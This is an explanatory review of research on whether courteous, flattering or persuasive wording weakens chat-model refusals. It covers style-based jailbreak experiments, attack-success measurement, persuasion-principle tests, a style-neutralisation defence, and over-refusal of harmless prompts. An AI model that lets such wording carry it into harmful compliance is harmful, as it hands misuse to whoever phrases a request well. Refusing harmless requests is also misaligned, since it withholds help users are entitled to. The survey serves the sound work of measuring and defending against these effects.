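# Do politeness and gratitude weaken language-model refusals?

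## What does it mean to say that courtesy weakens a refusal?

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, one fragment (a "token") at a time, how a passage continues. A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer users' requests and to refuse some of them, normally including requests for help with a crime. Many users believe that chat models respond better to polite people, and some researchers report that courteous wording gets models to answer requests they otherwise refuse. If so, a safeguard against harm depends partly on how politely a request is worded, which has little to do with how harmful it is. The claim is imprecise, though, because "polite" covers wordings that have little in common, and saying that politeness "works" can mean anything from one changed answer to a dependable attack.

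### How a chat model learns to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers fit the model to an enormous body of text. The product continues text fluently but has no settled habit of answering questions, let alone of declining them. Instruction tuning supplies the habit: developers show the model example prompts with good responses and train it to imitate the responses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out how refusal enters at this stage. Developers mix ordinary examples with a few in which a toxic prompt meets a safe refusal, and then minimise one loss over the whole mixture:

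$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y the target response, y_t its t-th token, and π_θ the probability that the model assigns to that token given everything before it. The formula treats a refusal, such as an apology followed by "I can't help with that", like any other text to imitate. The paper, citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that if refusals make up roughly 5% of the examples, that is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

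A model trained on so few examples has to generalise a lot, and it can generalise from the wrong features. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) distinguish a prompt's meaning from its surface vocabulary. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only how the refusals in the safety examples looked. When each refusal opened with a stock apology and then gave a reason, Llama-3.1-8B (a small open model from Meta) complied with 39% of a set of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. When Kim and Kim deleted the apology and kept the reason, compliance rose to 71%. Compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. The stock apology had apparently trained the model to respond to alarming words more than to harmful meaning. Courtesy is also a surface feature, so this result is a reason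 to take the courtesy claim seriously, but Kim and Kim did not vary courtesy.

After instruction tuning, developers use preference training to push the chat model towards responses that people, or another model, prefer, often with a reward model that scores each response. OpenAI's older safety training taught models to comply fully or refuse outright depending on the user's apparent intent, which can make refusals sensitive to wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, fully answered one request for technical information but flatly refused another request for the same information that sounded more plainly malicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI made the reward the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1 and both computed on the response, so an unsafe answer earns nothing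 however helpful it is. This should make phrasing matter less, but it can still matter because the same policy calls for a courteous refusal whenever a user states an intent to do harm, even if the information is otherwise permissible.

Models trained by different methods may also compute refusals differently. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written-out safety reasoning, and preference optimisation across three open models. They found that the training method, as well as the data, changed how a model computes a refusal. A courtesy effect in one chat model is therefore weak evidence about other chat models.

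### Refusal, compliance and attack success

A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Compliance is a response that delivers what the user asked for, even if it includes disclaimers. Many real responses fall between the two. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) sorted responses by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. Their partial refusals include responses that first object to "killing time" at an airport and then list ways to pass the time there, which count as compliance under the definitions above.

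How partial refusals are counted can change the measured refusal rate considerably. XSTest, which supplied one of Kim and Kim's test sets, contains 250 harmless prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, running with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of them and partially refused another 21.6%. Its refusal rate was therefore 38% if partial refusals count as compliance, or 59.6% if they count as refusals. If adding "please" only turned full refusals into lectures followed by an answer, the measured rate would fall under the first method but stay the same under the second.

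Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful. The mild requests that people like to try, such as asking for an insult, are often ones that a model had no good reason to refuse. If courtesy gets the model to comply with such a request, its behaviour has improved, but this is little evidence that courtesy weakens refusals of requests that the model ought to refuse.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model do what its training was meant to prevent. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a jailbreak attempt as a transformation τ that turns a harmful base prompt P into a new prompt τ(P). The model L produces a response, and a judge J, which may be a person or another model, labels it 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The attack success rate is the share of successes. With one attempt for each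 of n prompts, it is

$$\text{ASR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\,P_i\big)$$

The judge compares the response with the base prompt P, not with the transformed prompt τ(P). *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), explains that the transformation may change the wording so much that τ(P) no longer shows what the attacker wanted. Its definition also starts from a prompt that the model would normally refuse.

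In this notation, adding "please" is a transformation τ, and leaving the prompt alone is the identity transformation I. The effect of courtesy is the difference ASR(τ) − ASR(I). A 30% success rate on polite prompts does not by itself show that courtesy weakens refusals, because the plain prompts might have scored 30% too.

### Which words count as courtesy

Linguists have not agreed on what politeness is. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, lists accounts of it as formality, deference, indirectness, appropriateness, etiquette and tact, and criticizes researchers for confusing the everyday notion with the technical one. Brown and Levinson (1987) give the most influential technical account in *Politeness*. They based it on a close study of Tamil, Tzeltal and English, and meant it to cover both friendliness and formality. It rests on "face",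 a person's public self-image. Positive face is the desire for others' approval, and negative face is the desire to be unimpeded. A request imposes on the hearer, so speakers may soften it by showing warmth (positive politeness) or playing down the imposition (negative politeness). They can also speak "bald on record", without softening the request. The theory is useful here as a catalogue of wordings, which doesn't require a chat model to have face.

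The Stanford politeness corpus is the standard source of evidence on how people hear those wordings. In *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) collected requests that Wikipedia editors and Stack Exchange users had made to one another. Five people rated each of more than 10,000 requests as if a co-worker had sent it by email. The scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.7, and polite requests score above 0. Zhao (2026), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, later merged the corpus's categories with Brown and Levinson's into one list. Courtesy markers are words or phrases that make a request polite or grateful without changing what it asks for. The table sets the ones that matter for refusals beside both sources, with scores from the Wikipedia requests.

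| Courtesy marker | Example | Type, following Zhao's list | Average score in the Stanford corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please" inside a question | Could you please write it? | negative politeness | 0.49 |
| "Please" before an order | Please write it. | bald on record | −0.30 |
| Indirect question | Could you write it? / Can you write it? | negative politeness | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| Greeting | Hello! | positive politeness | 0.43 |
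| Deference | Excuse me, sir. | negative politeness | 0.78, but for praise |
| Formal register | It is requested that the text be brief. | negative politeness, where impersonal | no score |
| Thanks in advance | I'd appreciate it if you wrote it. | negative politeness (incurring a debt) | no separate score |
| Thanks for an earlier answer | Thank you for the last one. | positive politeness (gratitude) | 0.87 |
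| Thanks after a refusal | Thank you for explaining. | positive politeness (gratitude) | no separate score |

Human raters gave below-average politeness scores to requests that put "please" before an instruction, which is slightly surprising because that is the easiest way to make a prompt polite. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues suggest that an opening "please" usually signals a blunter request, which can make the courtesy seem insincere. But the raters scored whole requests, and politeness markers tend to occur together. The scores therefore don't show that adding "please" to a given order makes it ruder, let alone how a chat model will respond to it.

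The three kinds of thanks also differ from each other. A user who thanks the model in advance writes as if it will certainly comply. When a user thanks the model for an earlier answer, the conversation already contains an example of it complying. Thanks after a refusal usually comes with a second attempt at the request, so if the model then complies, the cause might be either the thanks or the repeated request.

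Deference can go beyond courtesy. In Zhao's list it means forms of address such as "Professor", but the Stanford corpus's example is "Nice work so far on your rewrite", which is a compliment. Politeness theory can count compliments as positive politeness, but a test of refusals should separate them from courtesy because flattery adds a claim about the model. Pleading adds a claim about the user's need, and claimed authority adds a claim about who is asking and why. Claimed authority is the most troublesome because, if developers train a model to judge intent, "I'm a nurse" is relevant information, whether or not it is true, while "please" adds no such information.

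### One request in five forms

Even a mild request is hard to make polite without changing something else.

| Form | Prompt | What changes besides courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Write a two-line insult about my friend's singing. | (starting point) |
| Polite | Could you please write a two-line insult about my friend's singing? | The order becomes a question, literally one about ability; three more words; two markers at once |
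| Grateful | Write a two-line insult about my friend's singing. Thank you in advance. | A second sentence; the prompt no longer ends on the request; the wording presumes success |
| Flattering | You are the funniest writer I know. Write a two-line insult about my friend's singing. | A claim about the model; a hint that the insult is comedy; the request starts later |
| Rude | Write a two-line insult about my friend's singing, you useless machine. | Hostile vocabulary; the user now seems angry, so the insult may look less like a joke |

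The flattering version could succeed because it flatters, or because "funniest" makes the task look playful. The rude version adds hostility as well as leaving out courtesy, so a gap between rude and polite prompts could come entirely from the hostile words, with "please" having no effect. Measuring the effect of courtesy requires comparing neutral prompts with polite ones, ideally with no other differences between them.

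### Three claims of different strength

People who say that politeness works on chat models may have any of three things in mind.

- **The average claim:** across harmful requests, courtesy raises the rate of compliance.
- **The some-cases claim:** for some requests and some models, courtesy turns a refusal into compliance.
- **The attack claim:** courtesy is a useful way to get harmful output from a model.

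The claim that courtesy weakens refusals in some cases is the easiest to support and probably the one most users have in mind, since a pair of screenshots seems to prove it. It can be true even if courtesy has no average effect. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests in their plain form, and adding "thank you in advance" to all 100 turns 6 of the refusals into compliant answers and 6 of the compliant answers into refusals. Users are likely to post only the first six changes, but the compliance rate is still 20%.

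A pair of screenshots may not establish even that courtesy weakens refusals in some cases. Chat models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. If a model complies with a request 30% of the time, polite or not, someone who tries it once plainly and then once politely has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of seeing a refusal followed by compliance, even though courtesy has no effect.

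Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive, inferential, and evaluative claims. In their hypothetical example, two jailbreak methods have success rates of 65% and 40% on the same system. The descriptive claim is that the first method succeeded more often in the attempts actually made. The inferential claim is that the gap would hold for a wider population of prompts. The evaluative claim is that one method is superior, which also requires an argument that the success rate measures the right thing. A polite prompt that got through once is descriptive evidence. The average claim is inferential, so it needs a defined population of requests and models and a fair sample from it, while the attack claim is evaluative.

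It also requires more than a positive average. A rise from 2% to 4%, in a large enough sample, would support the average claim but be of little use to an attacker. Xu and colleagues object to judging attacks by success rate alone, because it doesn't show whether an attack works again on the next run or carries over to other models. An attacker could also skip the courtesy and repeat the request. With the 30% request above, sending the plain prompt in ten fresh conversations gets at least one compliant answer about 97% of the time.

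## What happened when researchers made harmful requests polite?

Few researchers have measured how often models answer harmful requests that are worded politely. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, ran the largest such experiment and reported that restyling a harmful request can raise the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points. But politeness was only one of the eleven styles they tried, and the 57 points seem to come from all eleven together. Their figures for politeness alone are much lower and may not show an increase at all. A test of older OpenAI models provides better evidence that courtesy raises compliance, but it used a single polite sentence.

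### Eleven styles and sixteen models

Panda and Rai drew 512 harmful prompts at random from three public collections: 156 from MultiJail, 156 from JailbreakHub and 200 from HarmBench. They put each prompt into eleven styles: polite or formal, flattering, compassionate, curious, fearful, sad, pleading, scolding, threatening, passive-aggressive and angry. For each style, they made a template version by wrapping the unchanged prompt in fixed sentences that set the tone, and a rewritten version by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rephrase the prompt while keeping its meaning.

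Panda and Rai sent the resulting prompts to sixteen chat models. Eleven were open models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The other five included OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok 4. Panda and Rai set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to 0, so that each model always picked the most likely token. This removes most of the random variation that makes a pair of screenshots such weak evidence. GPT-4.1 also labelled each response "Ethical" or "Unethical", and the attack success rate was the share labelled unethical.

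The 57-point rise occurred with Llama-3.2-3B on HarmBench. The model gave harmful answers to 7.0% of the original prompts, compared with 62.0% with templates and 64.5% with rewrites. Other models' rates rose much less. On JailbreakHub, Grok 4's rate rose from 9.0% to 12.2% with templates and to 9.6% with rewrites. Every model's rate rose at least slightly on every collection.

In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3.3-70B declined to explain how to make a pickup truck blow black smoke, but listed some general steps when the same request was placed in the polite template. The temperature was 0, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This is decent evidence that polite wording gets past some refusals, although the template contains more than courtesy.

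Panda and Rai also broke the results down by style. The table shows some of those figures alongside the rates for the neutral prompts, the templates and the rewrites, each averaged across the sixteen models.

| Collection | Neutral | Polite | Angry | Best single style | All templates | All rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 6.9% (curious, fearful) | 19.8% | 28.8% |
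| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 11.7% | 10.7% | 12.8% (fearful) | 45.4% | 48.7% |
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 13.8% (curious) | 19.8% | 36.1% |

Politeness ranked sixth of the eleven styles on MultiJail, fourth on JailbreakHub and fifth on HarmBench. It beat anger on all three benchmarks, but by only half a point on MultiJail and one point on JailbreakHub.

### One neutral attempt against eleven styled ones

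The last two columns of the table are puzzling. On MultiJail, no single style did better than 6.9%, but the templates as a group reached 19.8%. If these columns gave the share of all styled prompts that worked, each figure would be an average of the rates for the separate styles and couldn't exceed the highest of them.

Panda and Rai seem to have counted a prompt as a success if any of its eleven versions worked. They do not state this rule, but they describe the rise as showing that "at least one linguistic style" gets past a model's safeguards. Every model's HarmBench rate, for both templates and rewrites, is also a multiple of 0.5%, as expected if they scored each of the 200 prompts once. Scoring all 2,200 styled versions separately would have given much finer steps.

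If this reading is right, neutral prompts got one attempt each and styled prompts got eleven. Eleven weak attempts succeed surprisingly often. If each has a 5% chance of working and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{11} \approx 0.43$$

So the measured rate could rise from 5% to 43% even if no style worked better than neutral wording. But real attempts are not independent, because a request that gets through in one style will probably get through in others. That may be why the pooled MultiJail rates are 20% and 29%, well below 43%.

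A fairer comparison would give the neutral wording eleven attempts as well. This would take eleven neutral paraphrases, or a higher temperature for both conditions, because at temperature 0 a model gives practically the same response each time it receives the same prompt. The pooled figures are a rough estimate of what an attacker could get by trying all eleven styles, but we can't tell from them whether any of those styles works better than plain wording.

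### Did polite prompts beat neutral ones?

The polite column is more directly relevant to courtesy. Polite prompts succeeded less often than neutral ones on all three collections, which at face value counts against the claim that politeness weakens refusals. But the polite and neutral figures may not be comparable.

The reason lies in another column of the paper, which gives each style's "unique" successes, meaning harmful answers that the neutral prompt had failed to get. For politeness these are 2.7% on MultiJail, 2.6% on JailbreakHub and 3.3% on HarmBench. The column ignores harmful answers that turned into refusals, so it can be positive even for a style that makes models safer overall. Suppose neutral prompts get 10 harmful answers out of 100, and politeness adds 3 but loses 5 of the original 10. The unique column would show 3%, although the success rate would have fallen from 10% to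 8%.

On JailbreakHub, polite prompts succeeded 11.7% of the time, including 2.6% where the neutral prompts failed, so both succeeded in the remaining 9.1%. Since neutral prompts succeeded 32.1% of the time, politeness would have had to prevent about 23 points of those successes while adding 2.6 points of new ones. For each of the other styles, the successes shared with neutral prompts come to between 7.8% and 10.2%. It is hard to believe that flattery, begging and threats each prevented more than two thirds of the neutral successes and left nearly the same remainder.

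A more likely explanation is that Panda and Rai divided the counts for each style by a larger total than they used for the neutral prompts, which would make every style look weaker than it was. They do not explain their denominators, so their figures cannot show whether polite prompts did better or worse than neutral ones, which is the comparison that matters most here.

The relative gap between polite and angry prompts is more reliable, because a wrong denominator would presumably shrink both rates in the same proportion. Polite prompts succeeded about 13% more often than angry ones on MultiJail, 9% more often on JailbreakHub and 77% more often on HarmBench. But hostility could account for the whole gap by making the angry prompts less successful.

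The judge, GPT-4.1, adds some uncertainty too. Panda and Rai checked it against two human annotators on 400 responses to HarmBench prompts in their original wording. It missed a harmful response in 6.0% of cases and wrongly flagged a harmless one in 1.5%. Those errors are larger than most of the gaps between styles, and nobody checked whether they are equally common when the prompt is polite. The judge also labelled responses by whether they were ethical, which is not quite the same as whether the model refused. One example in its instructions treats an irrelevant answer as ethical, so a model that tried to comply but produced something useless would count as safe.

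### What else changed in the polite versions

The polite template adds 34 words to the request. It opens with a formal salutation, asks for the model's expertise, says that the user would appreciate its cooperation, and ends by asking for an answer that is as clear and accurate as possible. This wording combines several courtesy markers, namely deference, an indirect question, thanks in advance and "please" before an order. It also contains two elements that are not courtesy, which are the mild flattery in the mention of expertise and the closing instruction about the quality of the answer, which presupposes that there will be one. If the template gets a harmful answer where the bare request did not, any of these elements might be responsible.

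The rewrites have a different problem: although GPT-4.1 had to preserve the meaning, a formal register tends to replace blunt words with abstract ones. In the paper's worked example, the original request uses a plain verb for killing, while the polite rewrite refers to casualties and asks for an outline of possible methods. The rewrite is just as harmful but contains fewer alarming words, which some models rely on, as Kim and Kim's experiment with stock apologies suggested. The original request also includes the word "please", so the neutral condition contained some courtesy.

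Some of the other styles changed even more. The fearful rewrite in the same example asks how a hypothetical third person might commit the act, and the curious one presents the question as idle wondering. Fearful and curious prompts were among the most successful in the experiment, perhaps less because of the emotion than because they distance the user from the harmful act.

A modest change in what a prompt asks for can have a large effect on refusals. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and asked instead for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 cases, the model then complied every time. Jordan made this change deliberately, whereas GPT-4.1 was not instructed to change what the requests asked for. Still, a rewriter that occasionally softens "give me instructions"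 into "explain" could produce a sizeable effect that looks like an effect of style.

### Removing the style again

Panda and Rai also tested a defence they call style neutralisation. Before a prompt reaches the chat model, GPT-4.1 rewrites it in a neutral tone, again with instructions to keep the meaning. The chat model receives only the neutral version, so any wording the rewriter removed can't help an attacker.

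The defence reduced the average attack success rate of the researchers' rewritten prompts across the sixteen models from 28.8% to 7.6% on MultiJail, from 48.7% to 5.7% on JailbreakHub and from 36.1% to 11.0% on HarmBench. The researchers interpret such drops as causal evidence that style, rather than some incidental effect of paraphrasing, accounts for much of the original rise in attack success.

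On JailbreakHub, neutralisation seems to have removed more than the added style. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 49.4% of the original prompts, 60.9% of the restyled ones and only 7.0% of the neutralised ones. Removing only the added style should have brought the rate back to about 49%, but it fell far below that, and the same happened with all sixteen models. GPT-4.1 must have also taken out something that was already helping the original prompts succeed. It was told to keep the phrasing short and natural, so it may have dropped details or framing that the prompts' writers had included for that purpose.

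This didn't happen in the other collections. Neutralised prompts succeeded slightly more often than the originals on HarmBench (11.0% against 10.4%) and somewhat more often on MultiJail (7.6% against 4.9%). But the JailbreakHub figures show that a model told to change only a prompt's tone can change much more. The same model wrote the polite versions under very similar instructions, so they too may differ from the originals in more than tone.

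Neutralisation could still be a good defence, since someone who runs a chat service may not care why harmful answers become rarer. But passing every message through a second model adds expense and delay. The rewriter might also remove information that should affect the answer, such as signs that the user is frightened or distressed. The experiment used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how the procedure affects ordinary requests. Panda and Rai also acknowledge that they did not test attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it.

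### Polite requests for disinformation

A smaller experiment compared polite and neutral wording more directly. In *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025) asked four OpenAI models for social media posts containing disinformation, using a polite, a neutral and an impolite prompt. These requests are less harmful than many in HarmBench, but a developer might still want a model to refuse them.

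Each prompt began with a description of Sam, a bad person who likes to spread disinformation, followed by a request for a post that Sam could write about one of eleven topics, including vaccine safety, climate change and the flat Earth. The neutral request was an order beginning with "Write", the polite one began "Would you please provide", and the impolite one included a statement that the user had no time to waste. Only the two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, had a system role, which is a standing instruction about what kind of assistant the model is. The models produced 19,800 texts, or 1,100 for each combination of model, system role and tone.

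Two of the researchers read the texts independently and counted a text as a success if it contained false or misleading content, with or without a disclaimer. They disagreed about fewer than 1% of the texts. These are the shares that succeeded.

| Model and system role | Polite | Neutral | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 78% | 67% | 59% |
| davinci-003 | 90% | 86% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, neutral role | 94% | 77% | 28% |
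| GPT-4, neutral role | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, "helpful" role | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-4, "helpful" role | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Compliance was higher with the polite prompt than with the neutral one by 11 points on davinci-002, 4 on davinci-003 and 17 on GPT-3.5 Turbo in its neutral role. GPT-4 complied almost every time regardless of tone, so politeness could barely raise its rate. For davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, rudeness had a much larger effect than politeness. The impolite prompt lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate by 49 points relative to neutral, nearly three times what the polite prompt added.

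These results are the best direct support for the claim that courtesy raises compliance, and 17 points is a lot. Their main weakness is that Vinay and colleagues used only one wording for each tone. A thousand responses to one polite sentence measure that sentence's effect quite precisely, but they are weak evidence about other polite sentences. The polite sentence also differs from the neutral one in more than courtesy, since it is a question rather than an order and asks the model to "provide" an example where the neutral prompt says "write". The impolite prompt demands the post without mentioning an example, which might make it seem more like a real attempt to spread disinformation.

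Another problem is that the researchers selected the prompts partly for the outcome the experiment was meant to measure. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn the neutral instruction into a polite version that was likely to be fulfilled and an impolite version that was unlikely to be. GPT-3.5 Turbo then showed the largest gap between polite and impolite prompts of any model they tested, at 66 points. It may have been good at writing prompts that would affect itself.

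The paper's p-values are also a little odd. It reports p = 0.0016 for the 11-point gap on davinci-002 and p < 0.0001 for the 4-point gap on davinci-003, but with equal numbers of texts, the larger gap should normally have the smaller p-value. The second figure may belong to the comparison with impolite prompts. Either way, the 4-point increase is the least convincing of the three.

When GPT-3.5 Turbo had the "helpful" role, its rate was 96% for polite and neutral prompts and 94% for impolite ones, so changing the system role almost eliminated the effect of tone. The role's exact wording is not quite clear. The published paper's methods say only that the model is a helpful assistant. *Emotional Manipulation Through Prompt Engineering Amplifies Disinformation Generation* (Vinay, Spitale and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, adds that the assistant's job is to help researchers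 understand disinformation by generating examples. If the models received the longer version, it gave them a legitimate reason to comply, which is very different from courtesy.

The two versions also describe the scoring differently. In the earlier one, a post with a warning against using AI for disinformation counts as a failure, while in the later one a disclaimer makes no difference. The success rates are the same in both, so the researchers probably corrected the description rather than the scores. A failure could be a refusal or a post that happened to be accurate, so part of the effect might be a change in what the models wrote rather than in how often they refused.

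### Questions and extra sentences

Turning an order into a question can weaken refusals even without any courtesy. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 100 harmful prompts, originally phrased as orders, in seven other grammatical forms. They tried every version ten times on sixteen open models with up to 70 billion parameters. A conditional phrasing was the most successful form on all sixteen models. Compared with the orders, it raised the share of prompts that worked at least once by 15 to 71 percentage points. Unlike Panda and Rai's neutral prompts, the orders had as many tries as each alternative.

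They also give a breakdown for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. It complied with none of the 100 harmful orders, but with 11 of the same requests when they were phrased as present-tense questions and 24 when they were phrased as conditionals. Sentence form alone can therefore have an effect as large as the one that Vinay and colleagues attribute to politeness, since the polite prompt's advantage on davinci-002 was also 11 points. The exact match is not meaningful, because the models are different and a question about how to do something is not the same as "Would you please".

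Klerings and colleagues also say a 2024 paper by Xhonneux and colleagues found more compliance with harmful requests when the wording was exaggeratedly polite, but they give no figures. "Exaggerated" politeness probably means more than adding "please", so the result may have the same problem as Panda and Rai's template.

Adding a sentence to a prompt can also change a model's behaviour whatever the sentence is about. In an informal experiment described in a blog post, the author placed one of nine fixed sentences before each of 440 harmful prompts and repeated the test 16 times. The six models were small and large versions of OpenAI's open gpt-oss, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. None of the nine sentences contained thanks or cleanly tested courtesy. The closest one complimented the model and then asked whether it could handle the task. Compared with the original prompts, adding this sentence lowered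 compliance by 33% in the OpenAI models, 14% in the Llama models and 15% in the Qwen models. These are relative changes, so a 33% fall would take a compliance rate of 30% to 20%.

The only reliable increase in that experiment came from an instruction to answer like a rigorous expert (p = 0.0024 across all six models, corrected for multiple tests). In the OpenAI models, all nine additions reduced compliance by between 28% and 41%, including advice to take a deep breath and answer calmly. Apparently almost any opening sentence made these models more cautious, so a researcher who tested only the compliment might have concluded that flattery strengthens refusals. To separate the effect of courtesy from that of extra text, an experiment needs matched filler, which is text of the same length and position with nothing courteous in it.

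### Which models remain untested?

Three searches of arXiv, the preprint server where most of this research appears, found no 2026 test of adding "please" or thanks to harmful requests, though there may be one elsewhere. Two experiments from September 2026 are fairly close to such a test, but neither isolates the effect of courtesy.

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, added a short ending to each of 296 harmful requests. The endings appealed to praise, trust, dependence or disappointment and also urged the model to comply, so a model that gave in might have been responding to the appeal, the instruction or both. The experiment mainly tested the effect of training. After the researchers fine-tuned three models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family on responses that flattered or validated the user, the models refused fewer of these requests, by 8, 25 and 28 percentage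 points. The effect of appreciative wording therefore probably depends on how a developer has trained the model, but the experiment gives no estimate of that effect.

Jordan tested much newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied what came before a request instead of how the user phrased it. Each request was mild, asking the model to single out one real institution for criticism. Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time when it had just refused a more extreme version of the same request. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance instead fell from 24.7% to 1.7% after such a refusal. All nine models in the study complied less often after first answering a harmless question on the same topic, with drops of between 4 and 35 percentage points.

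Users may thank a model for an earlier answer or after a refusal. In Jordan's results, such earlier turns changed compliance a great deal even without thanks, and a refusal made some models more compliant and others less. An experiment on thanks would therefore have to compare two conversations with the same earlier turns, one with thanks and one without. Comparing a grateful follow-up with a fresh request would mostly measure the effect of the earlier turns.

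Panda and Rai's study, Vinay and colleagues' study, and the informal experiment included no Claude or Gemini models. The newest OpenAI models they included were the two open gpt-oss models, which are separate from the GPT-5 line. GPT-5's absence is particularly important because its newer safety training should make phrasing matter less. The 17-point effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, is little guide to how "please" affects GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

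## What do studies of persuasion and of politeness in ordinary tasks add?

Researchers have rarely tested courtesy on harmful requests, but they have run two larger groups of related experiments. In one, a team led from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested whether persuasion techniques made models comply with requests they often refuse, but did not vary courtesy. In the other, several teams varied the politeness of ordinary tasks such as exam questions and mostly measured accuracy. Neither group can settle whether courtesy weakens refusals, but both help show how large such an effect might be and what could be mistaken for it.

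### Seven ways to persuade a model

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles from research on how people persuade one another. They asked GPT-4o mini either to call the user a jerk or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each principle and request, they wrote a treatment prompt that used the principle and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran each prompt 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations. GPT-4o mini also judged whether each response complied, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels by hand. The model complied in 33.3% of conversations with control prompts and 72.0% of those with treatment prompts.

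In a follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models that write out some reasoning before they answer: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. This time every request was for instructions to make one of six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and condition, or 126,000 in total. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

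The table gives the control rate followed by the treatment rate for each principle. The second column describes the insult prompts from 2025.

| Principle | What the treatment changes | Insult, GPT-4o mini | Lidocaine, GPT-4o mini | Six substances, three newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous AI developer, not someone ignorant of AI, promised the model's help | 32% → 72% | 5% → 95% | 25% → 35% |
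| Commitment | The model has already supplied a milder insult | 19% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model, not humans | 28% → 50% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user claims to have spent a lot of time, not a little, helping the model | 12% → 23% | 85% → 92% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | The model has 60 seconds to help, not unlimited time | 13% → 85% | 48% → 77% | 54% → 63% |
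| Social proof | The user claims that 92% of other models complied, not 8% | 90% → 96% | 1% → 18% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | The user says the model feels like family | 2% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 23% → 45% |

This is strong evidence that a few words can change whether a model complies, even when they don't affect how harmful the request is. In the follow-up, compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

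But the researchers chose requests that were easy to influence. For the follow-up, they picked six substances from a range in which the models neither always refused nor always complied. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the 16-point increase applies to borderline requests and probably overstates the effect on requests that models firmly refuse. A pilot with GPT-4o, the larger version of GPT-4o mini, gives some idea of how much this selection matters. It tested 49 combinations of request and principle. The model always complied with the control prompt in 12 of them and never complied with either version in another 10. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. If the other 22 count as no change, the average increase across all 49 is only about 6 points.

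It is also unclear how much more resistant the newer models are. Meincke and colleagues suggest that the increase shrank from roughly 40 points to 16 partly because the earlier request, for an insult, was easier. But in 2025 the increase for the lidocaine request was 38 points, almost the same as for the insult. The prompts also changed. In the 2025 authority prompt, an expert vouched for the request, whereas in the follow-up the expert was a character in a short role-play who asked the question. The smaller increase may therefore come from more resistant models or from less persuasive prompts.

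### Why praise is different from "please"

Liking and reciprocity, the principles closest to courtesy, had the smallest effects in the follow-up, at 7 points each, and neither effect came from saying "please".

In the insult version of the liking test, the user tells GPT-4o mini either that it is very impressive compared with other language models or that humans are very impressive compared with other animals. Both prompts continue with "Can you do me a favor?" and an assurance that the insult is fine. Because this courtesy is the same in both, it can't explain the 21-point difference in compliance between them. The experiment measured the effect of complimenting the model instead of humans.

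The reciprocity test resembles courtesy less than its name suggests. In both versions, the user claims to have researched a question for the model and asks for help in return. The versions differ only in the claimed effort, which is "little time" in the control and "all of my time" in the treatment. The 10-point gap on the insult is therefore the effect of claiming a bigger favour instead of a smaller one. A favour also implies that the model owes something in return, which "please" does not.

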